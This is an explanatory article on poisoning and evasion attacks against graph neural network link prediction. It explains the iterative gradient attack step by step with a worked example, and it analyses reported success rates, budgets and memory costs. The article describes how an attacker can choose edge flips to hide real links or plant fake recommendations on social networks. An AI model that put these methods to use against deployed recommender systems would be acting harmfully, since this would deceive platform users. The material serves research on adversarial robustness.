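# Poisoning attacks on graph neural network link prediction, and why some edge changes do little harm

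## Link prediction, graph auto-encoders and attacks on their data

Link prediction estimates whether two nodes of a network are connected, based on the edges already observed. The nodes may be people, with friendships as edges, or papers, with citations as edges. Older methods count the neighbours two nodes share or apply a similar formula. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the graph neural network (GNN) as the leading approach today. A GNN computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the vectors of its neighbours, and a further step uses two nodes' vectors to estimate whether they are connected.

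A link prediction model uses a network's known edges to predict others, so an attacker who can add or delete a few edges can change its output. In *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018) introduced the iterative gradient attack (IGA), which uses the gradient of the model's loss to choose which edges to change. They believed it was the first attack on link prediction. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, later attacked models that learn from the altered network. Neither attack always succeeds, and many edge changes have almost no effect, partly because of how the model turns edges into a score.

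### Friend recommendation as link prediction

A familiar use of link prediction is suggesting people you may know on a social network. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the system at VK, a Russian network whose graph has 194 million users and 28 billion edges. A GNN computes vectors for each user, and the inner product of two users' vectors is the score for suggesting one to the other. In a live trial, the system raised friend additions from recommendations by 16% over VK's existing one. Snapchat uses a similar approach. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that computed the vectors from a graph of recent interactions and used the friendships formed over the following days as the correct answers.

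Both companies have to keep the edges that the model is trained to predict out of its input. Suppose two people became friends on Tuesday, and the model is trained to predict this from Monday's data. If the input graph already contains Tuesday's edge, the model can read off the answer and learns nothing useful. VK therefore hides, for each training example, every edge that formed after the moment of the recommendation.

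Academic tests usually get the same effect by deleting edges at random. In *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, Kipf and Welling (2016) removed 15% of the links from three citation networks. They used 5% for validation, to choose settings, and 10% for the final test, and added an equal number of randomly drawn unlinked pairs to each set. Cora, one of the networks, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, so its test set contains roughly 543 links and 543 non-links, out of some 3.7 million possible pairs. The model trains on the remaining edges and then has to tell the removed links from the non-links.

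### From a table of edges to a score

The adjacency matrix $A$ is a table with one row and one column for each of the $N$ nodes. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 if not. Friendship has no direction, so $A_{ij}=A_{ji}$. A flip adds or removes one edge, and $A'$ is the adjacency matrix after an attacker's flips.

A GNN does not use $A$ raw, because a node with thousands of neighbours would then collect enormous sums. It first connects every node to itself, so that a node's own vector stays in the mix, and then divides by the degrees. If $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $d_i+1$, the degree-normalised matrix is

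$$S = D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}, \qquad S_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}$$

where the second formula holds for connected pairs and for $i=j$, and all other entries are 0. An edge between a user with 3 friends and a user with 8 gets the weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 9}$, about 0.17. An edge from the same user to someone with 99 friends gets 0.05. The altered graph has its own normalised matrix, $S'$. (Readers who go back to Chen and colleagues should watch for $\hat A$, which stands there for the normalised matrix in one place and for the attacked one in another.)

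The graph auto-encoder (GAE) of Kipf and Welling is the model that IGA attacks. Each node starts with a row of numbers in a matrix $X$. In a citation network the row can record which words a paper contains. Where no such features exist, $X$ is the identity matrix, so that each node starts as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues used only this second kind of input, which means that their model had nothing but the edges to go on. Two rounds of neighbour averaging follow:

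$$Z = S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S X W_0)\,W_1$$

The trained weight matrix $W_0$ turns each starting row into a shorter vector, of 32 numbers in Kipf and Welling's tests. With one-hot input, this gives every node its own trained vector. Multiplying by $S$ replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors. ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero. The second weight matrix $W_1$ shortens the vectors again, to 16 numbers, and the second multiplication by $S$ brings in the neighbours' neighbours. Row $i$ of the result, $z_i$, draws on nodes at most two steps from $i$.

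To score a pair, the model takes the dot product of the two vectors and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i\cdot z_j}}$$

A dot product of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a dot product of −2 gives 0.12. Chen and colleagues count a pair as linked when the score exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the dot product is positive. An attack on a single pair therefore has to change the sign of that pair's dot product.

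It isn't obvious why a dot product should find missing friendships at all. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, give an explanation by stripping the model down. Take away ReLU and the trained weights, start from one-hot vectors and average only once. The dot product is then

$$z_i\cdot z_j=(S^2)_{ij}=\sum_r S_{ir}S_{rj}$$

which is a weighted count of the neighbours that $i$ and $j$ share. Each shared neighbour $r$ contributes $1/\big((d_r+1)\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}\big)$, so a shared friend with 4 friends counts twenty times as much as one with 99. With two rounds the sum becomes $(S^4)_{ij}$ and takes in longer paths between the two nodes. The stripped-down version cannot be the whole story, though. Its dot products are never negative, so it would never score a pair below 0.5. In a full GAE the trained weights have to supply the evidence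 against a link.

The graph auto-encoder (GAE) is ten years old and still competitive. Ma and colleagues carefully tuned a GAE with trained starting vectors and several other improvements, and it came first or second on every benchmark they listed.

### The loss, and why it needs a weight

Training adjusts $W_0$ and $W_1$ to make a loss small. For the GAE this is the weighted cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_{i,j}\Big[w\,A_{ij}\ln P_{ij}+(1-A_{ij})\ln(1-P_{ij})\Big],\qquad w=\frac{N^2-\sum_{ij}A_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}}$$

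A connected pair adds to the loss when its score is low, and an unconnected pair adds to it when its score is high. The weight $w$ is the number of non-links divided by the number of links. The Facebook network that Chen and colleagues used has 4,039 users and 88,234 friendships. Each friendship fills two entries of $A$, so the table holds 176,468 ones among its 16,313,521 entries, and

$$w=\frac{16{,}313{,}521-176{,}468}{176{,}468}\approx 91.4$$

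Only about 1% of the entries are ones, so without the weight a model could reach a low loss by giving every pair a low score. The weight makes links and non-links count equally in total, and a real link with a score of 0.1 adds 91 times as much to the loss as a non-link with a score of 0.9. Ma and colleagues use the common alternative of including only a sample of the non-links in the sum.

This matters for attacks in two ways. First, the held-out test links are zeros in the training table, so a loss over all pairs pushes their scores down, and the model can recover them only if the surrounding edges give strong enough evidence for them. Second, $A$ is used twice, through $S$ in the averaging and as the targets in $L$, so an attacker who flips an entry before training changes both.

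The variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE), from the same paper by Kipf and Welling, computes a mean and a variance for each number in a node's vector. During training, it samples the vector from the resulting normal distribution. Its loss has an extra term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as these distributions move away from a standard normal one.

### Who attacks, and with what

Chen and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One is a fraudster who wants the system to recommend him, or his product, to a stranger, so he tries to make the model predict a link that does not exist (activation). The other is a data publisher who is about to release a network and wants to keep a sensitive tie from being guessed, so the publisher tries to make the model miss a link that does exist (dissolution). In this second case the attack protects privacy, and the model under attack belongs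 to someone trying to infer the tie.

A publisher can change any entry in the table, while a fraudster can mostly change only the edges at his own node. At VK an edge records a mutual friendship, so he can remove a friend on his own but needs someone's consent, or a second account, to add one.

Activation and dissolution are both targeted attacks, aimed at one node pair, the target link, or at a few of them. An untargeted attack tries to make predictions worse across the board. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life at which they strike, and for link prediction this distinction turns out to be the important one. An evasion attack alters the graph given to a model already trained. A poisoning attack alters the graph before the model is trained on it. Writing $\theta(A)$ for the weights that training on $A$ produces, the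 scores after each attack are

$$\text{evasion: } P\big(A';\theta(A)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{poisoning: } P\big(A';\theta(A')\big)$$

In the poisoning formula $A'$ appears twice because a GAE normally computes its vectors from the same graph it trained on.

A deployed system can be open to both evasion and poisoning. VK periodically recomputes its users' vectors from the updated graph and also retrains the model from scratch at intervals. A fake friendship would first work as evasion, under the old weights, and then as poisoning once the next model had trained on it. Utushkin and colleagues note, though not in the context of attacks, that a single new edge can affect many users' vectors.

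The budget is the largest number of flips the attacker may make, and researchers set it differently. Chen and colleagues tie it to the target's link degree, the number of other edges that touch either end of the pair. That is $d_i+d_j$ for an unconnected pair and $d_i+d_j-2$ for a connected one, and it averages about 190 on their Facebook network. Li and colleagues allow between 1% and 5% of all the links in the network. On Cora this comes to between 54 and 271 flips, and in their targeted tests the attacker can use all of them on a single pair, although the average paper there has only four links. Even a small percentage can therefore allow several times as many flips as it would take to rebuild the links around the target. Such a budget also treats every flip as equally difficult, as *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025)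 acknowledges for its own attack, but some flips are plainly harder than others for the fraudster.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes he is allowed to make. In the white-box setting, he has full knowledge of the model under attack (the victim), including its weights. IGA is in this setting when its victim is the same GAE that supplied the gradients. More often the attacker has the data but not the model. He then trains his own model, the surrogate, uses it to choose his flips, and hopes they also work on the victim. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) calls this case gray-box. According to *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), it is realistic for citation networks, since anybody can look up who cites whom while the owner keeps the model secret. It is much less realistic for a friendship graph, which outsiders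 see only in part.

Names for what an attacker knows are not consistent across papers. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* describes a "restricted black-box" attacker who has the complete past graph and trains a surrogate on it. The paper acknowledges that its results are therefore an upper bound on what a real attacker could do. The "strict black-box" attacker in *LoReTTA* (2025) knows nothing about the victim model's design, loss or gradients, but can still see the training data. Papers also differ in how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the victim's exact architecture, but both models in their experiments are VGAEs, so edge flips chosen on the surrogate have a good chance of also working on the victim.

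### How researchers measure the damage

The usual measure of a targeted attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of target links whose predictions the attack changes as intended.

Evaluating an untargeted attack requires measuring how well the model ranks the whole test set. ROC-AUC (AUC) is the area under a curve that plots correctly detected links against false alarms as the score threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real link scores higher than a randomly chosen non-link, so a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. To compute average precision (AP), pairs are sorted from highest to lowest score. AP is the average, over all real links, of the share of pairs up to and including that link that are real. A high AP means that the top of the list contains few false links.

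For example, a test set might contain four pairs with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, of which the first and third are real links. The real link outscores the non-link in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. The share of real links among the pairs ranked at or above each real link is 1/1 for the first and 2/3 for the second, and the average of these gives an AP of 0.83. If an attacker lowers the third pair's score from 0.6 to 0.45, the model misses that link and the attack counts as a success, but the AUC and AP stay the same because the order of the pairs has not changed.

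On clean data, Kipf and Welling measured an AUC of 0.910 for the GAE on Cora with word features and 0.843 without them. The VGAE reached 0.914 and 0.840, so the variational method made little difference on Cora, but the features helped considerably. When an attacker changes the edges, a model with features can still use those features, which the model IGA originally attacked lacked.

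## The iterative gradient attack, step by step

The iterative gradient attack (IGA) keeps the weights of a graph auto-encoder (GAE) fixed and changes edges to increase a loss, whereas training changes the weights to reduce a loss. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack Via Iterative Gradient Attack* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is a journal version of the original paper by Chen and colleagues, which appeared two years earlier.

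### From a trained model to a flip

The attacker first trains a GAE on the unaltered network in the ordinary way. He then writes down a second loss, which covers the target link alone. If $P_t$ is the model's score for the target, and $Y_t$ is 1 for a real link and 0 for a non-link, this loss is

$$L_t=-w\,Y_t\ln P_t-(1-Y_t)\ln(1-P_t)$$

$Y_t$ records whether the target link really exists, which may differ from its entry in the adjacency matrix. Chen and colleagues define the target as a link missing from the observed data, so $Y_t=1$ even though the matrix entry is 0. An attacker who wants to hide a link must therefore know that it exists, as a data publisher does.

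The next step is to differentiate $L_t$ by every entry of the adjacency matrix. The result is the structural gradient,

$$g_{ij}=\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The attack computes the gradient as if $A_{ij}$ could change by a tiny amount, although it can only be 0 or 1, and holds the trained weights $W_0$ and $W_1$ constant. Changing $A_{ij}$ affects the score by changing how much of node $j$'s vector goes into node $i$'s and by changing the degree of $i$, which rescales everything else that $i$ collects. Even an edge to an unrelated node can have a sizeable gradient, because adding it dilutes the rest.

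The exact form of the loss matters surprisingly little here. By the chain rule, for a target link $uv$ that really exists,

$$g_{ij}=-w\,(1-P_t)\,\frac{\partial (z_u\cdot z_v)}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

and for a target that does not exist the factor in front is $P_t$ instead of $-w(1-P_t)$. Either way, the factor is the same for every entry. IGA uses only the signs of the entries and their order of size, so the weight $w$ makes no difference to which edges it flips. An attacker with one target could differentiate the dot product directly and get the same list.

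The gradient matrix is usually not symmetric. $A_{ij}$ governs what flows from $j$ into $i$, and $A_{ji}$ governs the reverse, and the formula for the GAE treats these as separate quantities. The attacker has to change both entries together, so IGA replaces each pair of derivatives with their average, $\hat g_{ij}=(g_{ij}+g_{ji})/2$, and keeps one value per pair of nodes. (The derivative for changing both entries at once is the sum, which is twice the average. The ranking comes out the same.)

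IGA then ranks the pairs by the magnitude of $\hat g_{ij}$. A positive value means that the loss grows if $A_{ij}$ grows, so the attacker should add the edge. A negative value means that he should remove it. Often this is impossible because the edge to add already exists or the edge to remove doesn't. IGA skips these pairs, however large their gradient, and moves down the list until it has made $n$ flips. It then computes a new gradient on the altered graph and repeats the process. After $K$ rounds, it has used the attacker's full budget of $nK$ flips.

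### A worked example with seven nodes

Take a network with the edges $ua$, $ub$, $uc$, $va$, $vb$, $vd$ and $de$. Nodes $u$ and $v$ also share a real link, but it is missing from the table, and the attacker wants to stop the model from predicting it (dissolution).

A full GAE is too complicated to differentiate by hand, so let each node's vector be the plain average of the one-hot vectors of the node itself and its neighbours. There is one round of averaging, with no trained weights. The vector of $u$ then has 1/4 in the positions of $u$, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the vector of $v$ has 1/4 in the positions of $v$, $a$, $b$ and $d$. They overlap in $a$ and $b$, so the raw score is

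$$s=\frac{\text{shared members}}{(\text{size for }u)\times(\text{size for }v)}=\frac{2}{4\times4}=0.125$$

The example ignores the sigmoid and the 0.5 threshold because it is only about which edges rank highest.

Now let the edges have continuous weights. Write $x_k$ for the weight of node $k$ in the average for $u$, and $y_k$ for its weight in the average for $v$, with each node's weight in its own average fixed at 1. Let $m_u$ and $m_v$ be the two totals, both 4 at the start. Then

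$$s=\frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{m_u m_v},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k}=\frac{1}{m_u}\left(\frac{y_k}{m_v}-s\right)$$

A friend $k$ of $u$ raises the score if $k$'s overlap with $v$, $y_k/m_v$, is above the average for $u$'s list, $s$. For someone $v$ knows, the derivative is $\tfrac14(0.25-0.125)=0.03125$. For someone $v$ does not know, it is $\tfrac14(0-0.125)=-0.03125$. The pairs $ua$, $uc$, $ud$ and $ue$ therefore all have gradients of the same magnitude. Among these four, the only possible moves for an attacker who wants a lower score are deleting $ua$ and adding $ue$. The table covers all 21 pairs.

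| Pairs | Edge present? | Score gradient | Change that lowers the score | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ua$, $ub$, $va$, $vb$ | yes | +0.03125 | delete the edge | yes |
| $ue$, $ve$ | no | −0.03125 | add the edge | yes |
| $uc$, $vd$ | yes | −0.03125 | raise the entry above 1 | no |
| $ud$, $vc$ | no | +0.03125 | lower the entry below 0 | no |
| $uv$ | no | +0.0625 | lower the entry below 0 | no |
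| $de$ and the nine absent pairs among $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, $e$ | only $de$ | 0 | none | no |

These derivatives are for the undirected edge. IGA's averaging would halve all of them, because $u$'s vector depends on $A_{ua}$ but not on $A_{au}$, so one of the two derivatives is zero.

The edge $de$ has a gradient of zero because, with a single round of averaging, only edges that touch $u$ or $v$ affect the score. In the two-round GAE, $de$ would also affect it, since $e$ affects $d$'s vector, which in turn affects $v$'s.

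The six possible flips have gradients of equal magnitude, although their true effects on the score differ. They tie because half of $u$'s list is shared with $v$ in this example. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the list is shared, the gradient for deleting a shared friend is $(1-f)/f$ times as large as the gradient for adding an outsider. For a user with a list of 100, of whom 5 are shared, that ratio is 19, so an attacker would start with deletions.

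The same table serves for activation, where the attacker wants a higher score, if the moves are reversed to deleting $uc$ or $vd$ and adding $ud$ or $vc$. In terms of friends, $u$ should befriend someone $v$ knows or drop someone $v$ doesn't know. The attacker could also add $uv$ itself, and the gradient for that move is twice as large as any other. A fraudster who could add himself to the stranger's friends would not need an attack, so an implementation has to exclude the target pair. The pseudocode published by Chen and colleagues does not exclude it, and neither does the closely related pseudocode of Li and colleagues.

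Chen and colleagues' pseudocode mishandles the target pair in dissolution. It finds the position with the largest magnitude and, if no flip is possible there, continues without ruling that position out. In the example, $uv$ has the largest magnitude and cannot be flipped, so with $n=1$ a program that followed the pseudocode exactly would find $uv$ again in every round and return the graph unchanged. Chen and colleagues' prose makes it clear enough that the program should skip to the next pair that can be changed. Li and colleagues fix this in their version by marking each position as immutable once the program has tried it, and they count only actual flips toward the budget.

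### One round or many

Suppose the attacker deletes $ua$. The list for $u$ is now $u$, $b$ and $c$, and only $b$ is shared. Recomputing the score gradients gives 0.0625 for $vb$ and 0.056 for $ub$, so one of these should be deleted next. The edge $va$ was among the best to delete before the flip, but its gradient is now −0.021. Since $a$ is no longer a shared neighbor, $va$ only dilutes $v$'s vector, and deleting it would raise the score. With $n=1$, IGA deletes $vb$ rather than $va$. After that, $u$ and $v$ have no shared neighbors, and the raw score is zero.

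An attacker who computes the gradient only once cannot notice this. Chen and colleagues call the one-shot version the gradient attack (GA). It is IGA with $K=1$, so the attacker chooses all his flips from a single gradient. With a budget of two, he could easily choose $ua$ and $va$ from the tied list, and deleting $va$ would undo part of the effect of deleting $ua$.

For IGA, Chen and colleagues set $n=1$ for the highest accuracy and let $K$ equal the target's link degree. On Facebook, IGA therefore computes about 190 gradients for an average target, while GA computes one. However, GA's success rate against the GAE was only about half of IGA's or less. Intermediate values of $n$ are possible, and a larger $n$ should weaken the attack least when the flips hardly affect one another.

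Because IGA recomputes the gradient each round, a later round can reverse an earlier flip if the gradient at that pair has changed sign. The attacker would then have used two flips and left the pair as it was. Li and colleagues prevent this by marking positions, but they also take all their flips from a single ranking, so in that respect their attack is closer to GA than to IGA.

### How much of the graph the attacker can change

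Chen and colleagues define an unlimited attack, in which the attacker may change the edge between any pair of nodes, up to the budget. This fits the data publisher. In the single-node attack, the attacker may change only edges at one end of the target link, which fits the fraudster. This attack is also less conspicuous, because the stranger's list of friends doesn't change.

The restriction rules out nearly all pairs of users. The Facebook network has 8,154,741 pairs, and only 4,037 of them include a given user, not counting the target pair. In practice this weakens the attack much less than the counts imply, because changing most of the excluded pairs would have little effect. Chen and colleagues observed that the flips in successful unlimited attacks usually involved one of the target link's two endpoints. In the seven-node example, only pairs that include $u$ or $v$ have nonzero gradients.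 An attacker restricted to $u$ still has three of the six possible moves. After flipping $ua$, the attacker can no longer delete $vb$ but would delete $ub$ instead, with the same result.

*IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the loop to networks whose edges carry weights, such as the number of messages between two students, and attacks a model that predicts the weight of a link. In each round, the attacker slightly raises or lowers the weight of one existing edge, and adds no new edges. This removes the awkward step in IGA, because a weight can move slightly in either direction, which is the kind of change a derivative describes. *IGA-LWP* keeps the two levels of access under the names global and local.

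The global attack did more damage on three of the four networks. On the fourth, a network of scientific co-authors, the local attack raised the typical error (the root mean squared error) on the target links from 0.070 to 0.109, while the global attack raised it to 0.106. A perfect attacker would never do worse with the global attack, because it allows every change the local one does. The gap is small, and the figures are averages over ten runs with ten targets each, so it may be noise. But a greedy method can also produce this result occasionally, because taking the steepest step each time does not guarantee the best set of steps. Restricting the attacker to local changes can rule out steps that look best at first but lead to a worse result overall.

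Pu and colleagues also changed the same number of edge weights, half the target's link degree, at random. When they drew the edges from anywhere in the network, the error barely changed. On a metabolic network it stayed at 0.100, while changing the edges chosen by gradient raised it to 0.210. The choice of edges therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect.

### GradArgmax, and a check on the greedy choice

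Several groups developed this kind of attack in 2018. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018), an earlier paper from the group behind IGA, chooses node pairs by the gradient of a graph convolutional network, the kind of GNN from which the GAE is built, to keep particular nodes from being identified. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced GradArgmax, which attacks models that classify nodes or whole graphs. GradArgmax gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge, and differentiates the loss by these coefficients. It then works greedily, starting with the derivative of largest magnitude, and adds an edge where the derivative is positive or deletes one where it is negative. Apart from the loss, this is almost the same as IGA's rule, except that GradArgmax has no explicit skipping step. Under its formula,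 trying to delete an absent edge leaves the graph unchanged.

Dai and colleagues compared the edge chosen by gradient with the best possible choice, a test missing from the IGA paper. In their attacks on node classification, the attacker could delete only one edge within two steps of the target node, which left few enough options to try them all. On the Cora citation network, the classifier's accuracy was 81.0% before the attack. It fell to 78.5% when the deleted edge was random, 71.3% when it was chosen by gradient, and 70.7% when it was chosen by exhaustive search. So choosing by gradient worked in nearly every case where one deletion was enough to change the classifier's answer.

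That is encouraging for IGA, but it is about as easy a case as a gradient could have, because it involves deleting only one edge while the model's weights stay fixed. The task is also node classification, where a prediction depends on one node's vector, whereas a link score depends on two.

GradArgmax did much worse when the model's task was to count the separate components of a graph. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, with a model that used two rounds of neighbour averaging, it lowered accuracy to 69%. A genetic algorithm, which tries many altered graphs and recombines the most damaging ones, lowered it to 40% without using gradients. Dai and colleagues suspect the model's final step, which pools all node vectors into one and so spreads the gradient almost evenly across the entries. A GAE scores a link from just two vectors, without this pooling. Its gradients may therefore be more informative,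 though Dai and colleagues did not test link prediction.

### The cost in memory

The structural gradient has one entry for every entry of $A$, which is $N^2$ for a network of $N$ nodes. For the Facebook network, with 4,039 users, that is about 16 million numbers, or 65 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. For PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, it is about 389 million, or 1.6 gigabytes. The attack also needs to store $A$, its normalised version $S$ and intermediate results, many of them the same size. Chen and colleagues had a graphics card with 12 gibibytes of memory, enough for about eight tables of PubMed's size. They acknowledge that memory makes the attack difficult on larger networks.

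Ordinary GNN training avoids this problem by storing only the edges that exist. An attacker who wants to add edges can't do this, because the unconnected pairs are the candidates for new edges. For VK's 194 million users, the full table would have nearly $4\times10^{16}$ entries and occupy about 150 petabytes.

Narrowing the candidates beforehand helps. Dai and colleagues say that GradArgmax has a complexity of $N^2$ or more and cannot scale to large graphs without further approximation, yet they report a result for it on a network of financial transactions with 2.4 million nodes. This was presumably possible because the attacker in that test could only delete edges close to the target, which made most of the table irrelevant. A single-node attacker could save memory in a similar way, since he needs only the derivatives for his own row and column. Dai and colleagues' main method avoids the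 table by using reinforcement learning to choose one end of the edge and then the other. Its complexity grows with the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

### The weights stay fixed

IGA trains its GAE once, before the first round. Every later gradient comes from the altered graph but from the old weights. If the victim is going to train on the altered graph, this leaves something out, because the weights $\theta$ then depend on $A$ as well. The full derivative would be

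$$\frac{dL_t}{dA_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}+\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dA_{ij}}$$

and IGA uses only the first term. The second term is what a meta-gradient adds.

IGA keeps the model's weights fixed, so it is an evasion attack in form. This was not the norm, as the survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) classifies most existing graph attacks as poisoning.

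It is less clear whether Chen and colleagues also tested IGA as an evasion attack. They write that the altered network is "adopted as the input" for the GAE and seven other predictors. For most of those seven, that is enough to answer the question. A method that counts common neighbours has no weights to retrain. DeepWalk and node2vec learn a vector for each node from random walks on the graph, and changing the edges affects these vectors only if they are learned again, so any test of them on an altered network must be a test of poisoning. The GAE could have been tested either way, because its old weights still fit a graph with the same nodes, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained it.

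Chen and colleagues seem more likely to have kept the GAE's weights fixed than to have retrained it. They call the attack on the GAE white-box, which fits a victim that is the same model used to compute the gradients. They also report how many flips it took to change each prediction. With retraining, they would have had to train a new GAE after every flip, well over a hundred times for many Facebook targets. Neither point is conclusive, and the answer affects how to read the success rates against the GAE. Li and colleagues did retrain the victim when they used IGA as a baseline for their own poisoning attack, so their figures show how edges chosen for one model affect another model trained on those edges.

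## What the iterative gradient attack achieved in tests

Chen and colleagues tested IGA in 2018 on networks of scientists who had written papers together, yeast proteins that interact, and Facebook users. The attacker tried to hide a real link and could flip as many edges as the target's link degree. This limit averaged about 11 flips on the co-authorship network, 71 on the yeast network and 190 on Facebook. That is a tiny part of each network, but enough to delete every other edge at both ends of the target.

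Chen and colleagues compared IGA with three simpler attacks, including GA, the one-shot version of IGA, and an attack that flips pairs at random. If the random attack draws from all the pairs in the Facebook network, only about one flip in a thousand touches either end of the target, and most attempts with 190 flips touch neither end.

The third baseline is DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, designed it to hide a group of people from community detection software. Members of the group first drop some of their ties to one another, then use the rest of the budget to add ties to outsiders. Both steps make the group harder to detect, because the software looks for groups with many ties inside and few outside. DICE is still used as a baseline. *Community Concealment from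 Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version in which a parameter $p$ sets the share of the budget for deletions, and the rest goes to additions. The program picks the edges to delete at random from those inside the group. Chen and colleagues adapted the rule to a single target link.

### Success against the auto-encoder

Against the GAE, whose gradients the attacker was using, IGA hid between a half and two-thirds of the targets, or slightly more.

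| Attack on the GAE | Co-authorship | Yeast | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 56.20% | 69.52% | 52.84% |
| One-shot gradient attack (GA) | 25.18% | 36.99% | 15.05% |

DICE managed about 2% or less. The edges that IGA picked therefore mattered far more than the number of edges it changed.

The gap between IGA and GA is too large to be due to chance. The smallest number of targets that can produce both rounded success rates is 274, with 154 successes for IGA (56.20%) and 69 for GA (25.18%). If both attacks had the same 274 targets, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, and the gap is 31 points. The gap is widest on Facebook, where IGA succeeded three and a half times as often as GA. GA also has to choose the most flips from a single gradient on that dataset, so more of its choices are likely to rely on an outdated gradient.

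The attack failed on between 30% and 47% of the targets, even though the attacker knew the model's weights, could change any edge in the network and had enough flips to cut both ends of the target off from everyone else. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues write that a graph with "a few links perturbed" can fool the GAE. This is true of many targets, but the budget on Facebook averaged 190 flips, which is more than a few.

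### Link degree and a fixed number of flips

Chen and colleagues also tried giving the attacker the same small number of flips for every target, and grouped the results by link degree. With three flips on the yeast network, IGA hid 33.93% of the targets with a link degree of 2 or 3. The rate fell as the link degree rose, and above 12 it was zero. On the co-authorship network, a single flip never hid a link, whatever its degree. (Their discussion misstates the degree bands, so the table itself is the safer guide.)

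The 33.93% success rate may come from only a few links, since 19 successes out of 56 would produce it. It is still surprisingly low, because a target with a link degree of 2 or 3 has at most three other edges at its two ends, and three flips are enough to delete all of them.

One reason may be that the GAE does not depend only on a node's current edges. With one-hot input, each node has its own trained vector, the row $w_u$ of $W_0$. If $u$ loses all its neighbours and the weights stay fixed, the model still computes

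$$z_u=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_u)\,W_1$$

because every node remains connected to itself. Training chose $w_u$ and $w_v$ when the surrounding edges were in place, and nothing forces the dot product of $z_u$ and $z_v$ below zero once those edges are gone. Total isolation can therefore leave the prediction as it was. IGA may also have spent some of its three flips on additions, or chosen badly.

In the degree table, well-connected links are harder to hide with a fixed number of flips, partly because each edge counts for less at a node that has many. But this doesn't seem to hold when the budget grows with the degree, as it did in the main test. Targets with a link degree of 2 or 3 had a budget of two or three flips in that test, so the attack should have succeeded on no more than about 34% of them, yet its success rate for all the yeast targets was 69.52%. If the procedure was otherwise the same, the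 better-connected targets must have raised the average. So a user with many friends may be safe from an attacker who can make only three changes and still be at considerable risk from one who can make a hundred.

Facebook complicates this because it had by far the largest budgets of the three networks but the lowest success rate. The networks also differ in other ways, such as how many neighbours linked nodes share, and three networks are too few to separate the causes.

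### The single-node attack and the flip counts

Against the GAE, the single-node attack was clearly weaker than the unlimited one, although Chen and colleagues write that it is stronger. On the co-authorship network, a fraudster controlling only his own account hid 23.72% of the targets, compared with 56.20% for a data publisher using the unlimited attack. The single-node result is still respectable, considering how few pairs the fraudster can change.

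The flip counts are harder to make sense of. Chen and colleagues report the average number of flips per target along with each success rate, and an attack that fails uses its whole budget. Where an attack fails on every target, then, the average number of flips is simply the average budget. The random attack failed on every yeast target against at least three of the predictors, and its averages there were

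- 70.87 flips against the GAE,
- 141.78 against common neighbours,
- 26.00 against LRW3, which scores a pair by how easily a short random walk leads from one node to the other.

These numbers would be equal if the targets were the same for every predictor, because the budget depends on the target's link degree, not on the predictor. The target sets must therefore have differed. Most likely, Chen and colleagues attacked each predictor on links it had found before the attack, which is sensible because an attacker cannot make a model miss a link it already misses. But the success rates for different predictors then refer to different links.

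A different set of targets does not so easily explain a second discrepancy. The single-node attack on the co-authorship network used an average of 17.42 flips, but the failed attacks there imply an average budget of only 10.67, and no attack can use more than its budget on average. The targets were probably the same as in the two unlimited attacks, because the success rate of 23.72% is exactly what 65 successes out of 274 would give, and 274 also fits those two attacks. So either the single-node attacker had a larger budget than the stated one, or the number of flips is a misprint. If the budget was larger, the single-node attack was even weaker than its success rate suggests.

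### Transfer to other predictors

IGA computes its flips from a GAE, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the flips also worked against simpler methods. Success rates were close to 100% against common neighbours and the predictors based on random walks, much higher than against the GAE itself.

The flips transfer because the GAE's score depends heavily on shared neighbours. Lowering that score usually means deleting edges to those neighbours, which also lowers a count of shared neighbours. *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) works out the effect for nine formulas that give a pair a higher score the more neighbours it shares. Some also divide by the degrees of the two nodes, or give less weight to a shared neighbour with many other ties.

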